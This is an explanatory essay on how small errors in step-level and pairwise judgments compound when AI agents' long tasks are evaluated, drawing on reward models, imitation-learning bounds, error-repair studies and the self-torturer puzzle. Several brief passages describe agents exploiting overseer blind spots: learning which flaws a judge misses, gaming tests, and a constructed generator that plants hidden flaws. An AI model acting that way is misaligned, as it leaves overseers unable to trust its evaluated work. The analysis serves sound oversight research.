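# How Small Errors in Local Comparative Judgments Compound Across Long-Horizon Evaluation

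## Judging long tasks by many small comparisons

Evaluating an AI system requires someone to judge its work, such as whether a proof holds, whether a program does what the customer wanted, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to choose which system to release and to train systems, which makes whatever the judge rates highly more frequent. An overseer is a person or AI model whose judgments are used to evaluate or train another AI system. Overseers can read a short answer in full, but when the work runs to hundreds of pages, they often judge one step or one pair of items at a time without assessing the whole. Each of these local judgments has a small chance of being wrong, and a formula or another judge then combines them into a score, a ranking or a verdict. Depending on how they are combined, the small errors may cancel out, accumulate, or make the overall result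 meaningless.

### Why overseers judge parts

The most obvious reason to judge long tasks by many small comparisons is their length. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself, and its trajectory is the full sequence of steps it takes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports median trajectories of about 40 turns for a smaller model and 70 to 74 for a larger one on a common software repair benchmark. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a user keeps asking the agent for corrections, one agent took over 1,000 steps. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of coding requests with budgets of several hours each, and its reference solutions reach tens of thousands of lines.

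*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent and its helper agents generated about 13 million tokens (words or fragments of words). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need some 650 hours to read it all. Looking only at the end product is a poor substitute. As Pilditch and colleagues point out, a final score hides abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test.

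Reviewing many trajectories takes a long time even when each one is short. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an audit of AI agents in industrial workflows, human reviewers spend 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory, so a thousand would take between 130 and 200 hours. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Needs in Code Review* that most code changes submitted by agents receive no review, and that the raw trajectory behind a change is often too long for a reviewer to use. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when a task nears the limit of what experts can do, evaluators may need a model's help just to find the errors.

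An overseer judging one part of a long task can rate it or compare it with an alternative. Someone who rates steps from 0 to 100 has to mean the same thing by 70 on Friday as on Monday. Choosing the better of two items requires no such standard, a point that *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes about judging conversations with chatbots. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, say that comparisons also avoid differences in how generously or harshly people mark, and that people usually find them quicker. Much of AI training uses comparisons for these reasons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred.

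Comparisons have drawbacks. Each answer carries less information than a rating, because a choice between two items has only two possible values while a 100-point scale has a hundred. A hundred items also make 4,950 pairs, far more than anyone will compare in most settings. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which covers methods for judging computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that beats a very poor one by a wide margin.

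### A 100-step software task

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to change an online shop's billing program so that customers can pay in several currencies. Some steps read existing files, others edit code or run tests, and the last writes a summary of the change. An overseer marks each step sound or flawed after seeing it with the task description and the step before it. Nobody reads the whole trajectory. The horizon, the number of steps or links over which local judgments are combined, is therefore 100.

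The overseer can err by passing a flawed step (a false acceptance) or by marking a sound step as flawed (a false rejection). Suppose the overseer marks 99 steps in 100 correctly.

Even that figure covers only flaws that are visible within a step. For example, step 12 might store prices in cents and step 71 might read the stored numbers as whole euros. Either step would be fine in a program that used its convention throughout, so an overseer who sees them one at a time may have no reason to object to either. The overseer could then judge every step correctly, and the program would still charge customers 100 times the correct price.

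Marking 100 steps by hand is tedious, and a developer may have thousands of trajectories, so the overseer is often an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version as a model that receives the item to be judged and some fixed material, such as a list of criteria, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. Its speed matters when evaluation has to run continuously during training. However, it has access only to the text it receives, so if step 88 of the billing task reports that all tests passed, it cannot rerun them.

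### Three ways to combine local judgments

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes outcome supervision, which is feedback on only the final result, from process supervision, which is feedback on each step. For the billing task, outcome supervision might mean running the shop's test suite once at the end. Outcome supervision takes little work wherever an automatic check exists, but a failed test suite doesn't show which of the 100 steps was at fault. Process supervision locates the fault but requires 100 judgments.

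Because people cannot supply those judgments for every solution, developers train a process reward model, which learns from steps labelled by people or automatic methods and then scores the steps of new solutions. Lightman and colleagues' model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and they multiply the estimates to score the whole solution, so three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.684. Other designs add the step scores, as in the general formula for process rewards in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the third step's score drops from 0.8 to 0.01, the product falls to under 0.01, while the sum falls only from 2.65 to 1.86. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) mentions that some process reward models instead estimate the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. A flawed step can score well on that measure if the agent is likely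 to repair it.

**Turning pairwise wins into a ranking.** Suppose now that several agents have each attempted the billing task, and that the overseer compares short extracts from two attempts at a time. The usual tool for turning the wins and losses into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item one score, s, and sets the probability that A wins against B at

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

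If attempt A has a score of 1.2 and attempt B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and A should win 1/(1 + exp(-0.8)), or about 69 percent, of its comparisons with B. Adding 5 to both scores leaves this win rate the same, because it depends only on the difference. The difference is also the log-odds that A wins, since the natural logarithm of 0.69/0.31 is about 0.8.

In practice, the overseer supplies the wins, and a fitting procedure works backwards to find the scores that make those wins most probable. The scores then predict results for pairs that nobody compared. If attempt C sits another 0.8 below B, the model uses A's record against B and B's record against C to put A's chance of beating C at 83 percent. For 100 items, the model replaces 4,950 separate win probabilities with 99 free numbers, one fewer than the number of items because only differences between scores count. *Recent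 advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions. The comparison graph, which links each pair of items actually compared, must be connected, or no overall ranking exists. The preferences must also fit on a single scale, so the model cannot represent an overseer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Developers use the same formula to rank whole language models on public leaderboards and to score single answers in training. In training, the score comes from a reward model, a network that learns to score answers it has never seen compared. Christiano and colleagues took a clip's score to be the sum of the rewards of its moments, so that choices between clips yielded scores for single steps. They also adjusted the formula to account for careless raters. Under plain Bradley-Terry, mistaken choices become extremely rare once the gap between two items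 is wide enough, but real people make mistakes at some constant rate. They therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. Under that assumption, A's 69 percent becomes 67, and no item wins more than 95 percent of its comparisons.

Some questions can't be answered by totaling marks or wins. Whether a billing change is safe to release, for example, depends on many parts of the program at once. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for such tasks, which they called "beyond human scale", in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. An overseer breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a model, and combines the answers into an answer to the original. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can give them directly. The overseer repeats the process on harder questions, with the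 improved model as assistant.

For the billing task, the overseer might ask whether every stored price keeps its currency and whether refunds use the exchange rate of the original sale. Each subquestion covers only part of the code, so nobody has to understand all of it. Unlike a product or a fitted score, however, combining the subanswers is itself a judgment, made by someone who has seen them but perhaps little of the evidence behind them. An overseer can draw the wrong conclusion from correct subanswers, or fail to ask whether steps 12 and 71 use the same unit.

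### Random, systematic and correlated errors

An error rate of 1 in 100 doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the same measurement, with an average generally assumed to be zero. Suppose step 40 of the billing task deserves 7 out of 10, and an overseer who rates it afresh on four days gives 6, 8, 7 and 7. These errors are random, and the average rating is correct. If the overseer instead marks each step as sound or flawed, errors on a sound step can't cancel, because the only possible error is to mark it flawed. The overseer can instead take a majority vote over repeated judgments, which becomes more likely to give the right mark as judgments are added, provided that each judgment is right more than half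 the time and the errors are independent.

The JCGM defines systematic error, or bias, as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably over repetitions. An overseer who adds half a point to any step that comes with a confident explanation will do so on all four days. If every step comes with one, the average score over the trajectory will be half a point too high, whether there are ten steps or a thousand. LLM judges have several known biases of this kind. *CyclicJudge* (2026) lists biases toward longer answers and toward the judge's own writing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that a bias toward whichever answer comes first can remain even after a majority vote over repeated trials.

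Whether a judge's bias does harm depends on how the scores are used. When someone compares two attempts by subtracting one average score from the other, an extra half point on every step of both attempts cancels out, but an extra half point given only to the agent with the confident prose, and not to its terser rival, stays in the difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same distinction for LLM judges that compare two versions of a product. If a judge is equally accurate on both versions, its errors only rescale the difference between them, but if its accuracy differs between the two, it adds a distortion that more test tasks will not remove.

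Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together. Three LLM judges look at step 57, which formats Japanese prices with two decimal places. All three pass the step because none takes into account that the yen has no decimals in ordinary use, so their three votes give the developer roughly as much information as one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) quantifies this loss with a formula from survey statistics, in which k judges whose errors have an average correlation r are worth k/(1 + (k - 1)r) independent judges. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.5 independent ones. Errors can be correlated even if the judges have no consistent bias in one direction, as when all three are too lenient on step 57 and too harsh on step 58. A single overseer's errors can also be correlated across the steps of a trajectory, as when the overseer misreads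 the requirement on exchange rates and then misjudges each of the twenty steps that involve it.

### From one judgment to the whole

The overseer who marks 99 steps in 100 correctly should make about one mistake on the billing task. If the overall assessment is the share of steps marked sound, one wrong mark shifts it by one percentage point. If the change is accepted only when all 100 steps pass, one false rejection is enough to reject sound work. With independent errors, the chance that every mark is correct is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. If the only flaw is the mismatch between steps 12 and 71, all 100 marks can be correct and it can still be wrong to accept the change.

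The error of the overall assessment depends not only on the error rate of one local judgment but also on the rule for combining judgments, the horizon, and whether the errors lean one way or occur together. It also depends on whether anyone has selected or trained the agent to do well with this same overseer. An agent that has learned which flaws the overseer misses will produce more of them, so an error rate measured before that selection or training no longer applies.

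## When errors cancel, add or multiply

If the 100-step billing task ends in a total score, a step marked too high can offset one marked too low, but if it ends in a verdict that requires every step to pass, nothing can offset a wrong rejection. A mistake can also change later steps, which may raise the error rate as the task goes on. Errors grow at very different speeds in these cases, and simple arithmetic shows most of the difference.

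### Adding up scores

Suppose the overseer rates each step out of 10 and adds up the ratings. Each rating has a bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ, which is roughly the error's typical size. Over n steps, the biases add up to b × n. Independent random errors partly cancel. Their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to nσ², so their sum has a standard deviation of σ√n. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore quadruples the total bias but only doubles the typical size of the total random error.

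Suppose σ = 1 point and b = 0.1. On a single rating, the bias is a tenth the size of the noise, and a developer who checked a dozen ratings would probably miss it. When the ratings are added over n steps, the total bias bn equals the total noise σ√n at n = (σ/b)², or 100 steps. Beyond that point, bias is the larger part of the error. Halving the bias to 0.05 moves the crossover to 400 steps. Averaging the ratings instead of adding them doesn't change the crossover, because the noise shrinks to σ/√n and the bias stays at b.

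Correlated errors cancel less. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

nσ²(1 + (n - 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to see in any pair of ratings, but it makes a large difference over a long horizon:

| Steps | Random error, independent | Random error, correlation 0.01 | Bias of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
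| 400 | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 1,000 |

For large n, the standard deviation approaches nσ√ρ, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps, as bias does. Kohli's formula applies to steps as well as judges, and it implies that any number of such ratings carry no more information than 1/ρ independent ones, or 100 in this example. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives the same limit for repeated attempts from one starting point.

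Correlated random error still differs from bias because its direction can change from one trajectory to the next. An overseer may interpret one task too leniently and the next too harshly. Averaging over many trajectories cancels such errors but not a bias, though this doesn't help with a verdict on a single trajectory.

### When every step must pass

A program can be broken even if its steps add up to a high score. Emadi points out that systems trained on summed step scores learn to produce work that is mostly correct but invalid. A developer who needs every step to be right may therefore accept a trajectory only if the overseer passes every step. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this rule for AI models that check chains of reasoning.

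Suppose the overseer rejects 1 percent of sound steps and accepts 10 percent of flawed ones, with independent errors. A sound trajectory of 100 steps passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. A trajectory with one flaw passes if the overseer misses the flaw and accepts the other 99 steps, which has probability 0.1 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 3.7 percent. The sound trajectory is thus 9.9 times as likely to pass. That ratio is 0.99/0.1 at any length, because the factors for the other steps are the same in both products. A second flaw lowers the chance of passing by the same factor, to 0.37 percent.

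So a pass is as strong evidence of sound work after 500 steps as after 10, but passes become rare. Out of 1,000 attempts at the billing task, half of them sound and half with one flaw, the overseer accepts about 183 sound attempts and 18 flawed ones. If the task had 500 steps, the overseer would accept about three sound attempts and usually no flawed ones. To pass 90 percent of sound work at 100 steps, the overseer would need a false rejection rate of about 0.1 percent per step.

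How much the lost work matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Balcan and colleagues argue that false acceptances are often the worse error, because the system then builds on the flaw, whereas after a false rejection it can try again. Trying again takes little extra work if the overseer checks each step as it appears. Without an overseer, an agent that gets 5 percent of its steps wrong has a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 sound steps. If it redoes each rejected step until the overseer passes it, only about 0.5 percent of accepted steps are flawed, and all 100 are sound 59 percent of the time. This takes about six extra attempts per hundred steps, only one of them due to a false rejection. The calculation assumes that the overseer has a fresh chance of catching a flaw each time. It doesn't hold for a kind of flaw the overseer never notices, because the overseer will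 pass that flaw the first time it appears.

Correlated errors make a sum less reliable, but they can make the every-step rule reject less sound work. Suppose the overseer misreads the requirements in one trajectory out of ten and rejects 10 percent of its sound steps, but rejects no sound steps in the other nine. The false rejection rate is still 1 percent overall, but sound work passes 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if the errors were independent. The pass rate is higher because the false rejections are concentrated in a few trajectories, and one rejection is enough to fail a trajectory.

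### When a mistake changes the later steps

The calculations above treat the remaining steps as fixed. But if the overseer wrongly rejects step 12, the agent may rewrite its currency code, which would change steps 13 to 100. Researchers first worked out the mathematics of this kind of feedback for imitation learning, in which a learner copies the recorded actions of an expert. Recordings of a careful driver include many examples from the middle of the lane and almost none from the edge, so a car trained on them has almost nothing to copy once a small steering error takes it towards the edge.

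Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard bound for imitation learning in 2010. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it, a learner that departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step loses at most about εH² over H steps, and never more than H. The bound grows with the square of H because the learner can make its first mistake at any of the H steps and may then go wrong at every step that remains.

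Suppose ε is 0.001 and the learner loses one point for each wrong step. Over 100 steps, a learner whose mistakes don't affect later steps loses 0.1 points on average. If every mistake makes all later steps wrong too, the expected loss is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + ... + 1), or 5 points, which is within the bound of 10. Doubling the horizon doubles the expected loss in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second.

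In 2011 Ross and others proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers before acting again. It therefore gets examples from the edge of the lane. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives the resulting bound, in which μH replaces H², where μ is the most that a single mistake can reduce the score if the expert takes over right after it. If returning to the middle of the lane loses 3 points, the bound in the example falls from 10 points to 0.3, and it grows in proportion to the horizon.

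The improvement depends on mistakes being repairable. If the car goes over a cliff, even the expert can't correct the mistake, so μ is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm beats H² in the worst case, even if it can query the expert as it learns.

More recent theory shows that plain copying can do much better than the 2010 bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) trains the learner with a logarithmic penalty, which is severe when the learner gives a very low probability to what the expert did. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of whole trajectories is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the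 chance that the guarantee fails. This formula does not include the horizon. Balcan and colleagues note that the result requires the learner to be able to represent the expert's policy and to use the same parameters at every step. The quadratic bound thus describes the worst case when only the average error rate on the expert's own path is known.

Balcan and colleagues also find a case where the overseer is the learner. They construct a generator that, after one false rejection, produces reasoning with a hidden flaw almost never found in the overseer's training examples. Training the overseer only on recordings of an expert checker can then raise its false acceptance rate by a factor that grows with the complexity of the class of overseers. Training it on situations its own verdicts lead to, as in DAgger, avoids this.

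### Whether models err more after their own errors

These bounds say how much harm feedback could do. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how much it does in language models.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose, and larger models were just as vulnerable.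 Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, harder problems can't explain the drop in accuracy.

Prompting models to write out their reasoning before answering did not remove the effect, but it disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" models, which learned to reason before answering through reinforcement learning (training by reward). These models were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. For other models, deleting the earlier turns from the history reduced the effect. An LLM judge that marks 100 steps in one conversation, with its earlier marks in view, is in a similar position, which is a reason to use a thinking model as the judge or to remove the old marks.

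Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied more realistic work, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs used. Calling an unlisted tool raised the chance that the next call would also be unlisted by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling the usual rate. When the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful and failed runs stayed equally close to the list for the first half and separated only later. That fits a gradual accumulation of errors better than one fatal early choice. However, an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and an obstacle in the environment could force several unusual calls in a row.

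Counting one error many times can also make the error rate appear to rise. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested chains of up to eight tool calls, each using the previous call's result. At a depth of six, a small Llama model was right 57 percent of the time when given a correct history and 18 percent of the time with its own. But they had scored the calls against a fixed answer key, so every value after a wrong one was also marked wrong, however well the model handled it. None of the 869 calls made after an error matched the key. When they scored each call against the value the model actually had, earlier errors lowered accuracy by only 15 percent in the Llama model and 32 percent in another small model.

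An overseer of the billing task has the same choice between judging each step against a reference solution and judging it given the steps before it. If step 12 uses the wrong currency unit, every later step that uses stored prices is wrong by the first standard. By the second, those later steps may all be sound, and the trajectory has one flaw.

Different kinds of error can behave differently within a single task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model process 400 ledger entries, number them, and flag any it had seen before. The model never misnumbered an entry in 20 runs. Its error rate on sums stayed near 0.4 percent per step, while its error rate on recognising duplicates rose from 0.2 percent in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. Serval then altered the count in the model's record by 10, and the model kept counting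 from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval repeated the experiment with a reminder of the true count before each entry, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

### Must long chains fail?

According to a well-known argument, errors doom any long output from a language model. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an output of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 - e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially towards zero. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the argument's best-known advocate and still called such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. The formula is correct if three premises hold, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one.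 At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of an entirely correct output drops below half at 69 tokens.

Even when all three premises hold and the decline is exponential, how long a chain can be depends heavily on the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 693. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5, a 2025 model, could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Under the formula, that implies an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number.

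**Constant and independent errors.** *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens are decisions on which the rest depends, and that the number of such decisions grows more slowly than the text. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key decisions, each with a 2 percent error rate, and the other tokens are practically safe, the text comes out right 67 percent of the time. With a uniform error rate of 1 percent per token, it would come out right 0.004 percent of the time. The model is assembled from other people's findings and was not fitted to data, so it shows that accuracy could decline much more slowly, but not how slowly.

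*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that agents' results on a set of research and engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Ord withdrew that hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the failure rate falls as the task continues for every model tested. For an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, a constant rate predicts 6 percent success at four hours, while Hamilton's typical curve predicts about 20 percent. At 15 minutes, the constant rate predicts more success than Hamilton's curve, 84 percent compared with 74 percent. The data don't settle the extremes, since two curves that fit about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on the task length at which agents succeed 99 percent of the time.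 The failure rate can also fall even if no single run gets safer as it goes on, because hard tasks tend to fail early and leave the easier ones.

Errors can also cluster in ways that make results worse. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models long repetitive tasks and found that accuracy dropped sharply, typically between 10 and 300 items. The study attributes the drop to errors at different positions reinforcing one another, so the formula overestimates accuracy here.

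The last premise, **no repair**, matters most. Suppose that at each step, an agent's sound work becomes faulty with probability 0.01, and the agent repairs faulty work with probability 0.1. The share of runs that are faulty, x, levels off when as many runs go wrong as recover, so 0.01(1 - x) = 0.1x and x = 0.01/0.11, or 9 percent. The share is 6 percent after 10 steps, 8 percent after 20, and 9 percent from about step 50 on. Without repair, it would be 63 percent after 100 steps.

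This result requires that every error can eventually be repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state for failures that nobody can undo, such as a payment already sent. If faulty work in the example above has a 1 percent chance per step of causing such a failure, 93 percent of runs avoid one for 100 steps, but only 44 percent for 1,000. The decline is again exponential, at about a twelfth of the original rate.

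How often agents repair their own errors varies by model and task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them, or 52 percent, without help, typically in two or three steps. They fixed 55 percent of errors on desktop tasks (46 to 66 percent across three models) and 33 percent on the web. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a much smaller model repaired only 19 percent of its faulty steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that models that reason at length recover two to three times as often as others on problems that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on a test that rewards pattern-matching.

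Fixing an error is also easier than undoing its effects. In the billing task, an agent may correct its price format but leave a hundred wrong invoices in the database. *SecondChance* (2026) starts agents after an error has happened. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16 percent of cases, and in 27 percent when given a plan. These figures understate its skill, because more than half of the 129 cases have no known fix. Still, other models often corrected the error without completing the recovery.

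When agents leave an error in place, they often have information that contradicts it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample leaves out runs that were saved by a repair, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents repair errors.

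Repairing about half of all errors slows the exponential decline in an agent's chance of having no lasting error, but doesn't stop it. If an agent errs once in 100 steps and never fixes 48 percent of its errors, that chance is 62 percent after 100 steps and under 1 percent after 1,000. It falls to one half after about 143 steps, instead of 69 without repair. To reach a stable 9 percent, as in the two-state model, the agent has to notice almost every error that matters while it can still undo it.

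Repair also changes what the overseer should count. With the error and repair rates of the two-state model, an agent makes at least one mistake in 63 percent of 100-step runs but ends with faulty work in only 9 percent. An overseer who judges every step correctly but rejects any run containing a mistake would therefore reject more than half of all runs for mistakes the agent had already fixed.

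## Drift when each version is compared only with the last

A chain of judgments can also compare successive versions of a whole system. Suppose the developer of the billing agent releases a new version every month, and an overseer approves each one after comparing it with the version it replaces. This saves work, because the overseer needs only two versions and no absolute standard. After ten approvals, the developer may conclude that the latest release is at least as good as the original, although nobody has compared the two.

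### The "no worse than the last" argument

The developer's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each release is no worse than the one before it.
2. "No worse than" is transitive, so if C is no worse than B, and B is no worse than A, then C is no worse than A.
3. Therefore the last release is no worse than the original.

If "no worse" means that true quality is equal or higher, the relation is transitive, so the latest release is no worse than the first. But the overseer can't observe true quality, and can report only that no difference showed up or that the loss was within some tolerance. Each release may well be no worse than the last in that sense, but this relation isn't transitive, because losses too small to notice add up.

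Suppose the original version scores 90 out of 100 on a test, and the overseer approves any release that scores at most 2 points below its predecessor. If each of the next ten releases loses 2 points, the score falls to 70, even though every approval followed the rule.

That is the worst case, and the average case depends on the candidates the developer submits. In the following examples, their changes in score follow a bell curve and the overseer measures each change exactly. If the average change is zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the overseer rejects every loss of more than 2 points, the approved releases gain 0.6 points on average, so the score rises by about 6 over ten releases. If candidates lose 1 point on average with a standard deviation of 1, the approved ones still lose an average of 0.7, or about 7 points over ten releases. With the same average loss but a standard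 deviation of 2, the rule rejects enough bad candidates to keep the score about level. The rule lets quality drift down mainly when candidates are consistently a little worse than the current version.

Measurement noise makes small losses harder to catch. If each version attempts a fresh sample of 1,000 tasks and passes about 90 percent, the measured difference between two versions has a standard error of 1.3 points. A release that is truly 1 point worse than the last will then show a drop within the 2-point tolerance 77 percent of the time. After ten such releases, the total loss is 10 points. The separate comparisons could easily miss this loss, but a direct comparison between the original and the latest version would reveal it, because it is more than six times that comparison's standard error.

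### Indifference that doesn't carry over

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) developed a theory of preference for people who can't detect small differences. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's best-known example, in which a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If we prepare 401 cups, starting at one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time, the person will be indifferent between any cup and the next but will prefer the first to the last.

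Luce called this pattern of preferences a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of items, preferences form a semiorder exactly when there is a scale u and a fixed threshold δ such that

A is preferred to B if and only if u(A) > u(B) + δ

Indifference can therefore be intransitive even when the underlying scale is exact. Suppose an overseer prefers one release to another only when it scores more than 2 points higher. If three successive releases score 90, 88.5 and 87, the overseer is indifferent between neighbours but prefers the first to the third. The preferences themselves are transitive, because if A beats B by more than 2 points and B beats C by more than 2, A beats C by more than 4. A semiorder thus rules out preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

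The formula also implies that an overseer can rank two items that look equal by comparing both with a more distant one. The overseer sees no difference between 88.5 and 87, or between 90 and 88.5, but prefers 90 to 87, so the release at 88.5 must be better than the one at 87. An overseer who compares each version only with the last never collects this evidence.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) turned the problem of unnoticed steps into a puzzle about rational choice. A person wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he seems to have a good reason to take the money every week. Yet at setting 1,000 he would gladly give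 up all $10 million to return to 0.

At the start of each week, the self-torturer may also try other settings before the dial returns to his current one, so he can compare it with 0 and feel how far he has drifted. But he can't go back to 0 permanently. A developer who keeps old versions can make the same comparison and still go back to the original.

Several philosophers reply that some single step must make a difference. *Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) rejects Quinn's argument, and *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) explains the apparent contradiction in it. If the self-torturer feels no pain at 0, and each setting feels exactly like the one before, he feels no pain at 1,000 either. But he is in agony at 1,000, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before.

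Adjacent settings may differ only in how often the self-torturer feels discomfort. In an example from Voorhoeve and Binmore, he has an 82 percent chance of feeling none at setting 10 and an 81 percent chance at setting 11. He would need about 12,000 reports at each setting to make that gap twice its standard error. If the chance kept falling by one percentage point per setting, about 40 reports each would be enough to tell setting 10 from setting 30. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore reject the idea of a change so small that people always fail to detect it. The fixed threshold δ in Scott and Suppes's formula is a simplification, and an overseer who repeats a noisy comparison often enough can detect differences smaller than δ.

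*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about what people can feel. It leaves out the money and compares two lotteries. The first sets the dial at random between 0 and 999, and the second sets it one higher for every possible draw, so between 1 and 1,000. If no single step made the victim worse off, the second lottery would be no worse than the first, whatever the draw. But the second is clearly worse, because it replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of no pain (setting 0) with a 1-in-1,000 chance of agony (setting 1,000) and leaves the chances of every other setting the same. So at least one step must make the victim worse off.

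None of this identifies the harmful step. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The principle that one grain never matters must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Elson also points out that the problem doesn't depend on the steps being unnoticeable, since the self-torturer might feel each small increase and still think it worth $10,000.

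To show how the trade-off could work, Elson values the money at 5 units per setting and measures the pain, in the same units, as roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. Moving from setting 9 to 10 then adds 4.4 units of pain and is worth the money, while moving from 10 to 11 adds 5.9 and isn't. From setting 16 onwards, the self-torturer is worse off than at the start. With exact values, someone who weighs each step correctly stops at 10, while someone who treats every increase in pain as negligible continues past it.

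Another common reply, which Quinn favoured, is that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he planned to stop at 300, he has a reason to refuse setting 301 even though it would feel the same and pay more. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains only the mistake of someone who made a plan. A person who never made one and ends up at 1,000 has still gone wrong. White instead judges the choices by the plans that would have been reasonable at the outset, whether or not the person adopted one. He contrasts this with Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's view that the whole pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is.

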